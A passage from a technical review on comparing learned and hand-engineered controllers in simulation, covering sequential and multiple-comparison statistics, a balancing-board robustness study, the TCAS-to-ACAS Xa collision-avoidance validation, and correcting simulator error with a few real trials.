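where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before the trial. If the new policy is no better, this factor averages at most 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the experimenter looks.

The argument doesn't require r₁ and r₀ to be independent within a trial, so it also works for shared scenarios. Let a safe run score 1 and a violation 0. Scenarios in which both controllers have the same outcome leave the evidence unchanged, as in McNemar's test. If ξ stays at 0.5, a scenario where only the learned controller fails multiplies the evidence for the robust one by 1.5, and a scenario where only the robust controller fails halves it. If these discordant pairs, where exactly one controller fails, occur in the reconstructed proportions, the evidence would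 typically reach 20 after about 11 of them, or roughly 150 of the 500 scenarios.

Stopping there would have saved 350 scenarios per controller but weakened the evidence about the person. With no entries in 150 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% on the entry rate, compared with 0.6% for 500 runs. Stopping early makes most sense on hardware, where each trial takes time and labour. In a simulator, extra runs take little effort and can reveal rarer failures.

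Graded scores can shorten a test further. In five simulated manipulation tasks with a budget of 2,000 trials, N-SCORE needed 598 trials when the score gave partial credit for progress, while STEP needed 1,280 using only success or failure. On hardware, N-SCORE needed 286 trials out of 500 and STEP needed 376. However, partial credit for progress doesn't measure safety. Clearance could serve as a graded safety score, but its average can mislead, as noted earlier.

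Repeated checking is more of a problem when development is automated. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly retrains a robot policy, tests it and decides whether to promote the new version. The system promotes a version immediately only if its gain is at least 1.5 times the half-width of a 95% interval, and it checks smaller gains with a paired test such as McNemar's. With a stricter margin than in the original version, the system made 0.001 false promotions per run, compared with 0.005 to 0.021. Under the same rule, the robust board controller would have needed an advantage of about 3.9 points for immediate promotion, and it had 5.4.

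### Comparing many controllers

Harwani and colleagues compared three main controllers, two intermediate baselines and several partial versions on more than one outcome. Comparing every pair of k controllers takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 3 for three controllers and 190 for twenty. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

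The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. The board's main result would easily remain significant even if the team had made 1,000 comparisons, because multiplying its p-value by 1,000 gives only 0.011. Holm's method is less strict. It multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. *Measure First, Then Allocate* applies it within groups of comparisons that the researchers registered beforehand, so they can't leave out the unfavourable ones. The *NeutronGym* team reports more than a dozen tests and asks readers to treat only p-values below 0.001 as confirmed findings.

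AnyRank, developed by Badithela and colleagues, combines N-SCORE with a similar correction. When it settles one pair, it passes that pair's share of the permitted error to the others. It also runs more trials on controllers that are hard to separate. Badithela and colleagues report up to 50% fewer hardware trials than with Bonferroni, but the advantage is often smaller. For example, on artificial data for 20 controllers with at most 500 trials each, AnyRank used 9,075 trials and settled 182 of the 190 pairs, while Bonferroni used 9,220 and settled 175.

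Even thousands of trials may not produce a full ranking. With 5,106 real-robot trials of seven controllers, AnyRank identified the worst two but could not separate the other five. A popular alternative, the Bradley–Terry model, turns head-to-head preferences into scores and always gives a complete ranking. But its ranking after all 5,106 trials differed from its ranking after 2,450.

AnyRank draws a new environment for each trial, so it loses the benefit of shared scenarios. In a simulator it is usually easier to run every controller on every scenario, as Harwani and colleagues did, and correct the p-values afterwards.

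### When the simulated board is wrong

The uncertainty considered so far comes only from running 500 scenarios instead of infinitely many. But the models behind those scenarios are based on very little data. Of the team's 24 trial pulses, 19 were usable, and only 4 of those turned the board. Running more simulations could not make up for the lack of data, so the team changed the simulated board in ways the controllers did not account for and ran 300 scenarios for each change.

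In four of these tests, a parameter lay outside the range that the robust controller plans for. The board took 1.6 or 2 times as long to respond, moved 40% faster for a given weight shift, or drifted off its heading twice as fast.

| Simulated board | Learned: completed | Learned: violation | Robust: completed | Robust: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the models predict | 84.0% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 1.8% |
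| One parameter outside the range | 54.3–67.0% | 20.7–37.0% | 78.7–88.7% | 6.0–12.3% |
| Weight shift controls acceleration | not reported | at least 99% | not reported | at least 99% |

The robust controller remained safer in all four tests, leading by at least 8 percentage points, compared with 5.4 in the original test. But its violation rate rose to between three and seven times the original 1.8%, far outside the interval of 0.9% to 3.4%. That interval accounts only for random variation in sampling boards like those in the models. In the worst of the four tests, the robust controller did worse than the learned controller had done on the boards it was designed for.

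Errors in the model of turning did much less harm. The team halved the size of a typical turn, made it more variable, and made the tyre's grip depend on the direction of the pulse. The robust controller still completed 82% to 85% of missions, with violations in at most 1.3%. It doesn't use the size of a turn to decide when to brake, so an error in that size makes the mission longer instead of more dangerous. When the grip was persistently stronger than expected, the controller stopped deliberately in 24% of runs and had no violations. By the rule of three, the absence of violations limits the rate on such boards to about 1%.

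The last row of the table is for the board mentioned earlier, on which a shifted weight produces steady acceleration instead of a steady speed. Centring the weight slows the original board, but this one keeps coasting, so only a backward shift can slow it. Both controllers calculate stopping distances from the original model. The robust controller's margins allow for wrong values in that model but not for a wrong equation.

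The team measured the board's steady speed at only one weight position, and it lists the type of response as an assumption. It calls this the most safety-critical open question and says that answering it requires recordings of how the real board speeds up and brakes.

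## Aircraft collision avoidance: written rules against an optimised table

In September 2018, RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, accepted a new system for keeping airliners from colliding. The older system follows rules that engineers wrote, while the new one looks up its decisions in a table computed from a probabilistic model of aircraft and pilots. Much of the evidence for the change came from running both systems through the same simulated encounters, in some cases tens of millions of them.

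### Straight paths and written rules

The older system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners in the United States have had to carry since the end of 1993. It measures the range, altitude and rough direction of nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with their transponders. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), explains that TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines at their current speeds. If the time to the closest approach and the predicted distance are both below set thresholds, it issues a traffic alert, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, or a *resolution advisory*, which instructs them how to climb or descend.

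To choose an advisory, TCAS first predicts the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft, then issues the weakest advisory in that direction that leaves enough space. In the review's example, the aircraft need 400 feet of vertical space. Limiting or stopping the climb would leave less than that, so TCAS orders a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. The stronger order, 2,500 feet per minute, remains available.

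Many other rules cover uncertain measurements and when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. Changing one can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, so even small revisions need extensive analysis. TCAS also issued more unnecessary alerts as traffic grew, and engineers struggled to reduce them without making the system less safe.

### A table of costs

The newer system is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives crews the same vertical advisories as TCAS but uses a table to choose them. It describes an encounter with five quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. For every combination of these quantities, the table lists the expected future penalty of each possible advisory, and the system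 picks the advisory with the lowest penalty.

The designers set a large cost for a collision and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They also wrote a model of how an encounter develops, in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. A computer then fills in the table by *dynamic programming*, which starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. If c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, the table entry is

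C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) min C(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the advisories a′ available there. The entries for the next moment are already known, so each new one takes only a weighted average.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10. If the probability of a near-collision is 0.0005 with no advisory and 0.0001 with a climb advisory, the expected penalties are 5 and 11, so the system stays silent. If the first probability rises to 0.005, the expected penalty for silence rises to 50 and the system issues the climb advisory. In flight, measurements don't give the exact state, so the system averages the table's expected penalties over the states consistent with those measurements.

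ACAS X was optimised from a model, not trained as a neural network, and its behaviour comes from the costs and probabilities that its designers chose. They then spent 15 months adjusting it, alternating between simulated tests and changes to the logic. Researchers have tried compressing the table into neural networks, which became an early test case for software that proves properties of networks, but the table itself is the accepted standard.

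The case still bears on learned controllers, because the individual decisions came from optimisation and not from an engineer. Regulators had to judge such a controller by comparing it in simulation with a set of rules that had been in service for decades. The case is weaker evidence about networks trained by trial and error. Katz and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning for this task as often brittle and in need of careful tuning.

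### Encounters built from radar tracks

Two airliners rarely come close enough to need either system, so recorded encounters alone are too few for a test. Researchers fit an *encounter model* to radar tracks and draw new encounters from it. The main American model, the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Encounter Model (LLCEM), is based on nine months of tracks covering much of the continental United States.

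An encounter model typically consists of two Bayesian networks, which are statistical models of how variables depend on each other. One samples the starting conditions, such as altitude, speed and type of airspace, and the other updates the accelerations, climbs and turns, usually once a second. A correlated model samples the two aircraft's paths jointly, because air traffic control influences both. An uncorrelated model can sample each path separately for aircraft that are not under air traffic control.

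Fitting the model loses some detail because, as Underhill and Weinert (2021) explain in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, the models sort each variable into bins and treat all values in a bin as equally likely. An aircraft recorded at 600 feet and one at 1,000 feet count as the same. They also compared several models by drawing a million paths from each. Helicopters accelerated and turned much as other light aircraft do, but flew so much lower that their starting altitudes and types of airspace matched those of an older mixed model only about half the time. A system tested on one model's encounters may therefore face quite different ones elsewhere. The models they studied also contain no information about how often encounters happen, so a near-collision rate per encounter cannot by itself give the rate per flight hour.

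Another problem with the recorded tracks is that some of the pilots were already obeying TCAS, so a model fitted to them would generate encounters that TCAS had partly resolved. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how the European air traffic organisation used more than 12 million flight hours of radar data and removed the effect of an advisory wherever the aircraft had broadcast one.

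### The same encounters with each system

The simulator runs each encounter without a collision avoidance system, with TCAS and with ACAS X. The main outcome is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these are estimated to be real collisions. The runs without a system, called the nominal arm, supply the denominator of the risk ratio. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews respond.

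Lee and colleagues reproduce results that MIT Lincoln Laboratory presented to RTCA, for version 7.1 of TCAS and a late prototype of ACAS Xa.

| Encounter set | Encounters | Measure | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 2.18 | 1.74 | −20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 4.36 | 3.63 | −17% |
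| SA01 | 100,000 | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 411 | 187 | −54% |
| TRAMS | 293,101 | Alerts, counted by aircraft | 252,656 | 121,267 | −52% |
| TRAMS | 293,101 | Reversed advisories | 1,029 | 556 | −46% |
| TRAMS | 293,101 | Encounters where the aircraft cross in altitude | 3,196 | 1,582 | −51% |
| TRAMS, level flight 500 feet apart | 175,184 | Corrective alerts | 14,912 | 9,919 | −33% |

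Chance in which encounters were sampled can't explain the difference in the first row. If every encounter had equal weight, the rates would correspond to about 1,300 near-collisions with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS Xa. But the absolute difference is small, about one near-collision per 23,000 encounters.

The 54% in the third row needs more caution. SA01 is also the name of a known TCAS fault, in which the system sometimes failed to reverse an advisory that was making matters worse. A set built around one system's fault is weak evidence of which system is safer overall, as are scenarios found by searching for one controller's failures. The first two sets are better guides to ordinary traffic, and the gain on those is 17% to 20%.

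The European validation found a similar gain with an encounter model fitted to different radar data. The different data matter because the designers of ACAS X had repeatedly adjusted it after simulated tests, so results on American encounter sets may overstate its performance. The European model isn't fully independent, since it uses the structure of LLCEM. Its encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa improved safety by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories and by about 47% when one pilot didn't, and it issued about 60% fewer advisories overall.

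In one altitude band, 5,000 to 13,500 feet, TCAS prevented more near-collisions than ACAS Xa when both aircraft carried a system, though both systems prevented nearly all of them. EUROCONTROL puts this difference at about a tenth of the overall benefit, and notes that ACAS Xa makes up for it when one pilot does not respond. The validation also found encounters that ACAS Xa made worse, including one in which an aircraft followed another vertically and ACAS Xa caused a near-collision.

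Some of the other drawbacks come from alerting less. ACAS Xa issued an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In all the encounters where it issued none, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from them. When the other aircraft had no collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic alert at least five seconds before an advisory in 104 encounters, compared with 71 for TCAS. It also caused more deviations of over 300 feet from the planned altitude.

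### Shared noise, shared pilots

Both systems face the same starting positions and intended paths, but whether they also share sensor noise and pilot responses is a separate choice. The simulator that Lee and colleagues used has no sensor noise, and its pilots obey every advisory perfectly, five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones. Neither has any randomness to share, which makes the comparison precise but leaves out errors that occur in flight.

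EUROCONTROL gave both systems the same standard pilot model and ran the safety tests with and without surveillance noise. Its summary doesn't state whether both systems received identical noise in each encounter. Altimeter errors can be averaged over instead of drawn at random. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) calculates the risk ratio from each encounter's probability of a near-collision under a model of altimeter error, so neither system can benefit from a lucky draw.

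TCAS was designed for the standard pilot. Its rules predict the outcome of an advisory by assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, exactly as the simulated pilots of Lee and colleagues do. ACAS X plans for delays of varying length. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European research partnership that helped to validate ACAS Xa, distinguishes the standard model from a "typical" one with the wider range of responses seen in practice. Tests with the standard pilot therefore probably understate the advantage of ACAS X, and the larger gain when one pilot doesn't respond is consistent with this.

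Even when both systems face the same encounters, they differ in more than the table. ACAS X also estimates the other aircraft's vertical speed better, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this helped it in at least one encounter. It can also use ADS-B, in which aircraft broadcast their own satellite-based positions. In the European test, the gain depended on whether the other aircraft did so. The results support replacing the whole rule-based system with ACAS X, but they don't measure how much better an optimised table is than written rules.

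### Searching for the most likely failure

A safety regulator also needs to know how the new system fails. Ordinary random sampling seldom finds such cases, so Lee and colleagues searched for them with adaptive stress testing, mentioned earlier. It works as follows:

1. The program draws a starting position from the encounter model and keeps it fixed.
2. At each step of one second, it chooses a seed. The seed determines the pilots' next random manoeuvres, such as a turn or a change in climb. It can't alter the collision avoidance system or the pilots' responses to advisories.
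3. Each step earns log p, where p is the probability density of the manoeuvre. A run that ends in a near-collision earns a large bonus, and any other run loses points equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft.
4. The program repeats the encounter, building a tree of seed sequences and spending more runs on the promising branches.
5. After a fixed number of runs, it returns the sequence with the highest score.

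Adding log p over the steps gives the logarithm of the whole path's density. Once the program has found near-collisions, the highest score therefore belongs to the most likely one. To choose among seeds it has already tried, the program takes the one with the highest value of

Q + k √(log N / n),

where Q is the average score after that seed, N the number of visits to that point in the tree, n the number of times it has tried the seed there, and k a constant. The second term makes it return to seeds it has seldom tried. The method needs no access to the inside of the system. This was essential, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program. Replaying the seeds recreates any failure exactly.

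The search ran each of 100 two-aircraft encounters 2,000 times and found a near-collision in 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. As with any search, the 18% is not a failure rate. In some cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first flew hard against the advisory, or suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft as they were about to pass. ACAS X could prevent some of these near-collisions by alerting earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

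Encounters with three aircraft exposed a more serious weakness. The systems coordinate in pairs, with one sending the other a message not to climb or not to descend. In rare cases, all three aircraft received contradictory messages and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affects TCAS, and both teams were working on it.

### Where one system fails and the other does not

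*Differential* adaptive stress testing runs two copies of the simulator, one with each system, and gives both the same seed at each step. The search is rewarded when the first system has a near-collision and penalised when the second does. If neither does, the reward is higher when the aircraft in the first simulation pass close together and those in the second pass far apart. In effect, the search looks for discordant pairs in which only the first system has a near-collision.

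Once one system issues an advisory and the other doesn't, the same seed can produce different manoeuvres in the two copies, so some failures may depend on what the pilots did as well as on the advisories.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

| Search for near-collisions with | But not with | Paths found | Starting positions they came from |
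|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

In the first group, aircraft often climbed or descended very fast, sometimes while turning. TCAS resolved two of the published examples by alerting earlier. ACAS X waits longer to avoid unnecessary alerts, which can leave too little time at high vertical speeds. In another example, TCAS issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely, but following ACAS X's advisories led to a near-collision.

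TCAS more often failed by reversing its advisories. In one encounter, the aircraft approached head-on at the same altitude and crossed just as TCAS issued its first advisories, so obeying them brought the aircraft back together. TCAS then reversed the advisories, the pilots took time to react, and the aircraft crossed twice more before the near-collision. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them.

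The search found 39% more near-collisions with TCAS than with ACAS X. Lee and colleagues find this reassuring because random sampling also favours ACAS X. The agreement is weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, because paths from the same starting position are hardly separate cases and the number found depends on how easily the search finds each kind of failure. The descriptions of the failures are more useful than the totals, because a regulator can use them to see which manoeuvres become more dangerous when ACAS X replaces TCAS.

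### Überlingen and pilots who do something else

In 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen in Germany. The pilots of one aircraft had received conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS, and they followed the controller. A year earlier over Japan, the crew of a Boeing 747 had also followed a controller instead of TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that the 747 missed another airliner by a few metres and that the two aircraft were carrying 677 people.

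Katz and colleagues count TCAS's fixed assumptions among the factors in the Überlingen collision. TCAS predicts what will happen if the pilots comply with its advisories, and can perform badly when they don't. Reversing the other aircraft's advisory might then help, but older versions often failed to do so if the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. According to FlightGlobal, European researchers found eight other events in five years in which this fault occurred and only chance prevented a collision. Version 7.1 of TCAS reverses advisories more readily. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested it by simulating more than eight million encounters derived from recorded tracks, including some in which one pilot ignores the advisory. Aviation authorities also instruct pilots to follow a TCAS advisory over an air traffic controller's instructions.

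Even a small share of unresponsive pilots can account for much of the remaining risk. Suppose both aircraft carry TCAS and one pilot ignores it in a tenth of encounters. If that pilot's aircraft is treated as unequipped, the risk falls to 1/8 of the original in those encounters and 1/62 in the others. The encounters with an unresponsive pilot would then account for about 46% of all near-collisions. The real share could be larger, since AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* (2026) mentions a study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly, although it doesn't identify the study.

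This makes the 47% gain with an unresponsive pilot at least as important as the gain with pilots who respond perfectly. But ignoring an advisory is a milder test of the system than obeying an order that contradicts it, as happened at Überlingen.

### From simulation to a standard

Flight tests played a smaller part in measuring safety. During development, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 encounters in two major tests, all scripted to keep the aircraft safely apart. The team used them to check the simulator, gather pilots' opinions of the alerts and find faults. These flights could not have measured the near-collision rate. Even 279 flights drawn at random from real encounters, all without a near-collision, would only have put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate, about 50 times the simulated rate for TCAS on LLCEM. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months across the United States,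 which led to changes in its traffic alerts and tracking.

RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, jointly published the standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS in November 2022. A European Union regulation took effect on 10 March 2025 and, according to FlightGlobal, lets larger airliners carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS 7.1. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes ACAS Xa as the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS 7.1 in European airspace. Equivalence is an easier standard to meet than superiority. The simulated evidence for it is much stronger than a 17% to 20% gain alone would suggest, because ACAS Xa would still be no worse than TCAS if that gain were modestly overestimated.

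The change from TCAS to ACAS Xa is under way but incomplete. The FAA now lists its equipment standard for TCAS as historical, and the International Federation of Airworthiness says ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. In January 2026, however, US lawmakers were still considering a bill that would have the FAA plan for the widespread adoption of ACAS Xa.

The two systems share some gaps, which a comparison between them can't reveal. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington. TCAS issued a traffic alert but no advisory, because it withholds advisories at low altitude. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA's programme manager testified that ACAS Xa would have done the same. In simulations of the collision, ACAS Xr, a prototype for helicopters, gave the helicopter's crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact and significantly reduced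 the risk.

### Could flying confirm the difference?

Passenger jets now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours and fly just over 75 million hours a year, according to Katz and colleagues. That is one collision every eight or nine years. If all of these jets carried ACAS Xa, it would take about 26 years without a collision just to show that the rate was no higher than today's.

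Confirming a 20% reduction would take far longer. If half of all flights used TCAS and half used ACAS Xa, an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the 5% significance level would require about 350 collisions in the TCAS half, which would take some 6,000 years at the current rate. Detecting a 47% reduction would take over 900 years. Counting near-collisions would help, but if there are ten for each collision, detecting the 20% reduction would still take about 600 years, during which traffic, procedures and aircraft would change many times.

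The alert rate is much easier to check, because both systems broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory, and the FAA and other organisations already collect these messages. If ACAS Xa issues 60% fewer advisories, the difference would be clear once TCAS aircraft had issued a few dozen and ACAS Xa aircraft had flown the same number of hours on similar routes. This would confirm an important operational benefit, since crews that receive fewer needless alerts may trust the remaining ones more. It wouldn't show that ACAS Xa prevents more collisions, because a system can also reduce alerts by missing dangerous encounters.

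Analysts can test the safety claim less directly with recorded encounters. They can remove the effect of any advisory from the radar tracks, then replay the encounter in a simulator with each system. Each system then faces the same encounters, which it would not in separate fleets, and the traffic is real rather than generated by an encounter model. EUROCONTROL used recorded encounters in this way to compare alerts, and in 2022 recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service. But the pilots' responses are still simulated, so analysts would need real data on how crews react to each system to check that part of the comparison.

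## From a simulated difference to safety in deployment

Regulators judging ACAS X could draw on encounter models fitted to radar tracks and on decades of service with TCAS. Most comparisons of controllers have much less to connect the simulator to the world. Suppose a learned controller violates safety in 1% of simulated runs and a hand-engineered one in 2%. An operator who installs the learned controller for that reason is relying on four premises:

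- The test includes each kind of scenario about as often as it occurs in use.
- The simulator's errors affect both controllers alike.
- The violation that the test counts stands for real harm.
- The machine, its software and the people around it match those in the test.

### The error that more runs leave in place

Let s_c be controller c's violation rate in the simulator and p_c its rate in reality, on the same mix of scenarios. The controller's model error is e_c = p_c − s_c. Subtracting one controller's rates from the other's gives

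p_L − p_H = (s_L − s_H) + (e_L − e_H).

The real difference is therefore the simulated difference plus the learned controller's model error minus the hand-engineered controller's. The two errors cancel if they are equal, just as a scale that reads 2 kilograms too heavy still gives the right difference in weight between two suitcases. Otherwise, the real ranking of the controllers can be the reverse of the simulated one.

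| | Learned | Hand-engineered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated violation rate | 1% | 2% | −1 point |
| Model error | +3 points | +0.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Real violation rate | 4% | 2.5% | +1.5 points |

More simulated runs would not reveal the problem, because extra runs and shared seeds reduce only the sampling error in s_L − s_H. With 100,000 separate runs per controller, the 95% interval for the simulated difference would be about −1.1 to −0.9 points, far from the real difference of +1.5.

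The learned controller remains safer as long as e_L − e_H is smaller than its simulated lead, here 1 point, so the errors don't have to be equal. If real conditions doubled both rates, the errors would be 1 and 2 points, and the learned controller's lead would grow to 2 points.

### Rankings and rates

Engineers rarely expect simulated rates to be exact. They usually argue that rankings transfer better, because many simulator faults, such as a floor that grips too well, make the task easier for every controller.

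Robotics researchers have tested this by running the same *policies* (learned controllers) in a simulator and on a real robot. They mostly use two measures of agreement, which *SimFoundry* (2026) defines. The Pearson correlation is close to 1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones. The *mean maximum rank violation* is based on pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. Each policy is assigned the largest difference in real scores among the misranked pairs that include it, or zero if there are none, and the measure is the average of these values.

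An early example was SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks from 2024 that ranked vision-language-action models in the same order as real-world tests. Later studies mostly found similar results. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policies on two tasks, with matched object positions and the same definition of success in both settings. Its simulator, a reconstruction of the real scene, ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but underestimated their success rates. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations for four policies on four tasks, but its simulator scored them slightly too high. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports accurate rankings in environments that were new to its simulation method, using 20 real runs per policy in each environment.

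*Interactive World Simulator* uses a neural network as the simulator to predict what the robot's cameras will see. *RoboWorld* (2026) used the same approach to replay a public robot contest with eight policies and had a language model score the videos. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard and a rank correlation of 0.970, about what swapping two neighbouring policies in the ranking would produce. Agreement improved with more trials. According to *Physical AI*, such simulators have two sources of error, the predicted motion and the judgement of the outcome. A model that judges safety from video could miss a light collision even if the predicted motion is right.

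These results support using simulation to separate good policies from bad ones, but they are much weaker evidence for comparing two controllers that are both fairly safe. A random ordering of three policies would match the real ranking one time in six. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulation with reality on one task, in which two policies succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both. *Interactive World Simulator* also included versions of policies from partway through training, and weak policies make a high correlation easier to reach.

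For example, suppose five policies succeed in 20%, 50%, 80%, 96% and 97.5% of real runs, and in 25%, 55%, 85%, 99% and 98% of simulated ones. The last two are the illustrative reversal from the table above, where success means no violation. The simulator ranks these two in the wrong order, and the one it ranks higher fails 1.6 times as often as the other in real runs. Yet the correlation between real and simulated success rates is 0.999, and the mean maximum rank violation is 0.006, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst).

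An average bias can also hide the problem. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgery, reports the *mean bias error*, the simulated success rate minus the real one, averaged over paired evaluations. If the simulator overrates one controller by 2 percentage points and underrates the other by 2, this average is zero, but the simulated difference between them is wrong by 4 points.

Real trials are too few to settle small differences. With 20 real runs per policy, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A larger study covered in *Physical AI* used the video model Veo and more than 1,600 real evaluations of eight policy versions on five tasks for two-armed robots. That averages about 40 evaluations per version on each task, enough to find large differences but not to distinguish violation rates of 1% and 2%. The study also looked for safety violations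 and included conditions unlike those in training, which most of the other studies leave out.

### When training finds the simulator's faults

The argument for rankings assumes that a simulator fault helps every controller about equally. Training can break this assumption because it searches for whatever behaviour scores well in the simulator. If a simulated robot can slide along a wall that would stop a real one, training may find shortcuts that depend on sliding. A hand-engineered controller with a rule to stay 30 centimetres from walls doesn't benefit from the fault. The learned controller's simulated failure rate is then far too low, while the hand-engineered controller's is about right.

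The effect needs no obvious bug. Suppose 100 candidate controllers have real violation rates that average 10% and vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The simulator misjudges each one by an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. If both follow a normal distribution, the candidate with the lowest simulated rate will on average appear about 3.5 points safer than the rest. The real share of that lead is

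V_real / (V_real + V_error),

where the two terms are the variances of the real rates and of the errors. Here it is one half. This resembles the bias from tuning on test seeds, but fresh evaluation seeds can't expose it, since the simulator makes the same mistake on every seed.

Tuning a control law's gains in the simulator carries the same risk, but less of it, because a few gains allow fewer kinds of behaviour than a network does. The quadrotor comparison by Kunapuli and colleagues fits this pattern, because switching from idealised to realistic motors ruined the learned controller and hardly affected the geometric one.

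A common countermeasure is to vary the simulator during training, so that the controller can't rely on a trick that works only in one setting. Chaffre, Wheare and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* for a small underwater vehicle that had to hold its position. A network adjusted the settings of a classical controller while the vehicle moved. The network had trained on a simulated model of a different vehicle. In a real tank, with two thrusters stirring up currents, the team reports that it performed three times as well as a controller with the same structure but fixed settings optimised from a model. So a learned controller does not always have the larger model error, and one that adapts to what it measures may have the smaller one. However, the study measured how well the vehicle held its position,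 not how often it did something dangerous.

Experimenters can look for unequal errors without a physical test by changing the simulator and running both controllers again. When the balancing-board team did this, the robust controller kept its lead until the equation of motion was wrong. Both controllers then failed nearly every time. This method tests only the faults that experimenters think of. In one experiment described below, results from two versions of a simulator with different lighting had a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation between simulated and real results never exceeded 0.72.

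### Correcting simulation with a few real trials

A better way to deal with model error is to measure it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. The experimenter runs n scenarios both in reality and in the simulator, and a further N in the simulator alone. If Y is a real score and f the simulated score for the same scenario, the simplest version of the estimate is

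average of f over the N simulated scenarios + average of (Y − f) over the n paired ones.

The second average estimates the simulator's error and removes it. The whole estimate has variance

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

More simulation shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. The method improves on real trials alone only if Y − f varies less than Y. When simulated and real scores are equally variable, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for this to hold.

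The team tested it with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each row of the table is based on 60 paired trials.

| Policy and test | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Saving in real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

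In the first test, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, the gain levelled off within 5,000 simulations and was almost no larger at 50,000.

The last two rows differ only in whether the test included the fourth starting position, which was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality. Without it, the simulator could no longer predict which trials would go well, so most of the 0.59 correlation had come from this one large and obvious difference in difficulty.

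The mathematical guarantee requires all the scenarios to come from the same distribution. The extra simulated objects came from a separate library, because Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching computer models. They removed objects without a real counterpart, but this makes the distributions similar rather than identical. To get correlations this high, they also used the same random seeds in both settings and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions.

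SureSim evaluates one policy at a time, but the same arithmetic works for a comparison. The experimenter runs both controllers in each real scenario and in its simulated copy, then replaces Y and f with the real and simulated differences between the controllers. The correction term then estimates e_L − e_H, which determines whether the ranking holds.

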